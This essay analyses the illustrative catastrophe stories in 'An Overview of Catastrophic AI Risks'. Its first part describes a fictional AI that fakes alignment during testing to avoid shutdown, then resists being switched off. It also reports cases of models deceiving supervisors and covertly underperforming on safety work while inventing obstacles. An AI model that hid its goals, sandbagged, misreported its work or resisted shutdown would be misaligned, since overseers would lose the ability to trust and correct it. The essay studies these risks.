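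The company hopes that the system now has the goal of being helpful, but the system has learned to "play along" with the tests and kept a goal of self-preservation that the extra training failed to remove. After its release it is very helpful, because it understands that people would otherwise shut it down. Users come to trust it, supervise it less and give it more power. Once shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it starts to pursue other goals and protects some of its hardware against being switched off. By the time people notice, they may be unable to stop it from harming or killing those who get in its way.

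The tests fail because good behaviour has two possible explanations. An AI that wants to help people will pass, but so will an AI that wants to survive and knows that failing would be dangerous. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 80 have good goals, 10 have bad goals and show them, and 10 have bad goals and hide them perfectly during tests. Testing removes only the 10 that show their bad goals. Of the 90 that pass, 10 are still dangerous, so the share of hidden bad systems rises from 10% to about 11%. The tests halve the number of bad systems but don't show which of the remaining systems can be trusted.

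Retraining the systems that fail can make this worse. Some might acquire better goals, but others might only learn to pass the tests, and the company cannot use the same tests to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to produce lower emissions under laboratory test conditions, so that regulators rewarded cars for passing the test in the belief that they were clean.

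Volkswagen's software had an easier task than the AI in the story, which has to recognize every test. If the AI mistook just 1% of tests for real use and misbehaved in those, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500 independent tests. So realistic and varied tests could still catch an AI that recognized most tests but not all. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend research into how AI models work internally, which might reveal a system's goals more directly than its behaviour does.

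The paper's examples of AI deception were fairly simple. Meta's CICERO, which played the strategy game Diplomacy, withheld information about its plans from supposed allies. A robot arm that researchers were training to grasp a ball learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. This shows that training can reward the appearance of success, but the arm did not need to detect that it was in training.

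In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions during training would affect future models. The fictional AI similarly realizes that it is in training and takes that into account. But it does so to protect itself, whereas GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

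OpenAI saw a different part of the story happen with its own model. According to its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

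As in the story, the model appeared to cooperate while holding back, although some staff noticed here. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The motive seems to have been different from the one in the story. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The experiment does not show a model that wants to survive or that waits for people to depend on it before acting.

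That last step depends on people as much as on the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international off-switch that would let countries deactivate AI systems quickly. It could save time in an emergency, but a government would hesitate to use it if hospitals and power grids relied on those systems. The off-switch would be far more useful to a country that had kept other ways of running its hospitals and grids.

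## How have readers used and criticised the stories?

Readers of "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" have mostly discussed its four sources of risk and said little about its five stories. A few people recommend or reuse the stories, but direct criticism of them seems rare. The most relevant objections come from wider disputes about whether detailed scenarios help people judge risks, and whether talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does.

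### Who uses the stories?

The clearest use of the stories outside the Center for AI Safety is by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), the institute's short guide to how AI could cause a disaster, ends by recommending the Overview and gives the page number of each of the five stories.

Eisenpress supports most of the guide's own scenarios with a real event or experiment. The section on rogue AI describes a test in which GPT-4 played a simulated stock trader. Researchers gave it a tip but warned that trading on inside information would be illegal. GPT-4 obeyed at first, then used the tip when pressure to make a profit increased, and lied about it to its simulated manager. Someone who then reads "Treacherous Turn" has therefore already read about a real model deceiving its supervisor. But GPT-4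 was hiding one trade, which is much easier than hiding its goals through months of testing and use.

The other clear use is in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a textbook by Hendrycks, the Overview's lead author. Its opening chapter covers the same four risks and includes "stories that illustrate how such risks might play out". Hendrycks evidently thinks the format works for students, though an author's reuse of their own idea is weak evidence of its influence on others.

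Many people will have come across the Overview's arguments without the stories. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter announcing the paper described the four risks and some of the proposed remedies without mentioning the stories. It used real examples, such as a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users and an AI fighter pilot that beat an Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded an audio version of the web summary by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also leaves out the stories.

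FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023), a long news article about the paper, doesn't mention the stories either. It does describe an imaginary case from the introduction to the chapter on malicious use, in which researchers open-source a biology model that someone then uses to make a weapon. In the Bioterrorism story, the startup tries to restrict its model to approved researchers and fails. A reader of the article would learn that reckless researchers are dangerous, but not that a half-hearted precaution can have the same result.

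### What did forum readers make of them?

The Effective Altruism Forum posts containing Bioterrorism and Weak Safety Culture have no comments. The Center for AI Safety's post containing Treacherous Turn has one, from a reader who found the concept of a treacherous turn "both captivating and alarming" and had translated the text into Spanish. The chapter explains that concept before the story begins, so the comment doesn't show whether the story helped. Dan H commented under the introduction with a page-by-page guide to the paper that lists four of the stories, but nobody took up the invitation to discuss them.

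This silence is hard to interpret. Readers may have found the stories reasonable, skipped them, or thought a few hundred words of fiction weren't worth arguing about.

Criticism of the rest of the paper should not stand in for criticism of the stories, since it may not apply to them. For example, one objection to the Overview's argument about natural selection is that AI systems do not mutate as organisms do. The argument may still hold, because developers deliberately create plenty of variation. But even if it failed, the events in "Autonomous Economy" could still happen. Companies in the story automate for profit, which doesn't depend on any analogy with biology.

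### Does detail make a story too convincing?

Supporters of concrete scenarios argue that details make a claim easier to check. The claim that AI could help terrorists is hard to disprove. But if a story describes terrorists obtaining a model, then designing, making and releasing a virus, a biologist can point to the step that looks wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides evidence about one of those steps, although it was not meant to test the story. Writers can also discover, by writing out the steps, that an attack would be harder than it had seemed.

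Stories are also memorable. Some supporters credit the 1983 films *WarGames* and *The Day After* with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war. But a film can persuade a president even if it is unrealistic, so these examples are also a reason to be careful with stories.

The main worry is that adding details to an event can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called it the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

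In one of their experiments, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average. Yet an invasion is only one possible reason for suspending relations, so the longer description cannot be more probable than the shorter one. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by supplying a cause.

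The same thing could happen to a reader of Bioterrorism. Suppose we divide the story into five steps:

1. The model leaks.
2. The extremists use it to design a suitable virus.
3. They succeed in making the virus.
4. They release it without being caught.
5. It spreads widely before anyone detects it.

If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The story is therefore unlikely to come true even though each step is likely.

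These numbers are only an illustration, and 80% is surely too high for some of the steps. If designing the virus and making it each had a 20% chance, the total would fall to about 2%. But someone who estimated each step separately, ignoring how the steps are connected, would get too low a total. A group that has managed to design a virus is probably more skilled than most, which improves its chances of making one.

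The five stories contain few unnecessary details by the standards of fiction, since they name no countries or dates. However, leaving out details can hide how much has to go right for a story's events to happen, and it makes the story harder to check. The bioterrorism story, for example, covers the design of the virus in a single sentence, in which the AI "successfully designs exactly the kind of virus" that the group wants. That work could involve dozens of steps, any of which might fail.

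### What does an unlikely story tell us about the risk?

Even if the events in the story "Bioterrorism" are very unlikely, AI-assisted bioterrorism could still be likely. The general risk must be at least as probable as any one story about it, because each story describes one way it could happen. Extremists might instead steal a model, for example, or use an open-source biological design tool.

Critics who show that a particular story is improbable have not shown that people can ignore the risk, because the chances of an attack by other routes can add up. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

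But this reply gives only a minimum, and the minimum may be tiny. If each of the ten routes had a chance of 0.01%, the total would be about 0.1%. We can't learn from a story which of these figures is closer to the truth, since we could write the same story in either case. We would need evidence about how many routes there are and how often people fail at each step. A vivid account of one route can easily distract from gathering that evidence, because it feels like an answer to how likely the disaster is.

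### Do catastrophe stories distract from present harms?

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe in general have also argued that attention is limited, so people who worry about imaginary disasters will worry less about biased algorithms, surveillance or lost jobs. If they are right, the criticism would apply to these stories too.

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to this criticism in a list of frequently asked questions at the end of the Overview. They argue that society can deal with both kinds of problem, just as it researches different diseases at once. They also think the problems are connected, because AI that mainly benefits the wealthy worsens inequality today and could make it extreme later, and mass surveillance could help a totalitarian government stay in power permanently. They cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the decisions most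 critical to a system's safety come early in its development.

The argument about connections is the most convincing of these, because a law that limited surveillance could protect people now and also make a permanent tyranny less likely. The comparison with diseases shows that a society can work on two problems at once, but not that it will give each enough attention. The estimate about early decisions, which comes from a report on buying aircraft, supports starting work on safety early, but we can't tell from it whether that work would take time or money from something else.

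Some of the stories include problems that already exist. Autonomous Economy begins with AI taking over office work, and in Weak Safety Culture a hacker tries to break into a bank's network, which is an ordinary crime. Biased AI appears only in Treacherous Turn, where the company tests for it, among other things, before release. A critic could fairly complain that the story treats bias as a routine check before the real danger.

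In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then asked how concerned the participants were about various risks.

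Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms. People were also already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that worrying about the future always reduces concern about the present.

However, a headline is much shorter than a story, and a survey taken soon after reading cannot show what people will care about months later. The experiments also measured public opinion, whereas some critics are more concerned about what governments and funders do. A minister could remain worried about bias and still spend the available money on preventing pandemics. Researchers would need to look at budgets and laws to test whether this happens.

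### How else could one describe an AI disaster?

Eight days before the Overview appeared, Critch (2023) introduced *TASRA*, a paper written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that also contains invented stories. The two papers organize their stories differently. Critch and Russell wanted a taxonomy with a place for every possible large-scale harm from AI, so they sorted harms by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they intended it.

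This produces six types of harm. Harm can come from many developers with no one clearly responsible, from AI with a bigger impact than its makers expected, or from AI that turns out worse than they expected. It can also come from makers who knowingly accept the damage, from criminals, and from states. The "production web" story illustrates the first type. In it, automated companies increasingly do business with one another, until whole industries form a closed loop that people cannot control. The story closely resembles Autonomous Economy.

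An exhaustive list of types makes gaps easier to see. A writer who has a heading for harm caused by states has to consider what a government might do with AI, whereas the Overview warns about totalitarian rule but has no story about it. Such a list still can't include every disaster, because each type contains countless possible stories. Some stories are also hard to sort. The bioterrorism story could count as a crime, since the extremists use the model to kill, or as a product that turned out worse than expected, since the startup wanted to cure diseases.

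*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses diagrams instead of stories. It argues that discussions of AI catastrophe lack concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. It cites the Overview for its four categories, but its review of earlier work does not discuss the five stories as examples of such accounts, perhaps because the stories skip many technical steps.

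Its method is to identify a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draw a flowchart of how one leads to another. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Someone could intervene at each step, so a regulator could use the chart to check for steps that have no safeguard.

For Weak Safety Culture, such a chart could easily link a model that is good at hacking to a break-in and then to stolen secrets, but it might miss the harder question of why executives went ahead after hearing a clear warning. A story can include the meeting in which they talk themselves into it, when this disaster was easiest to prevent.

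The paper also rates each risk on seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional and how far it reaches. It rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", which it defines as mostly affecting those directly involved in the activity. That seems wrong for a pandemic, which would mostly kill people not involved in the attack. The mistake is easy to overlook in a list of ratings, but anyone who had just read the Bioterrorism story would probably notice it.
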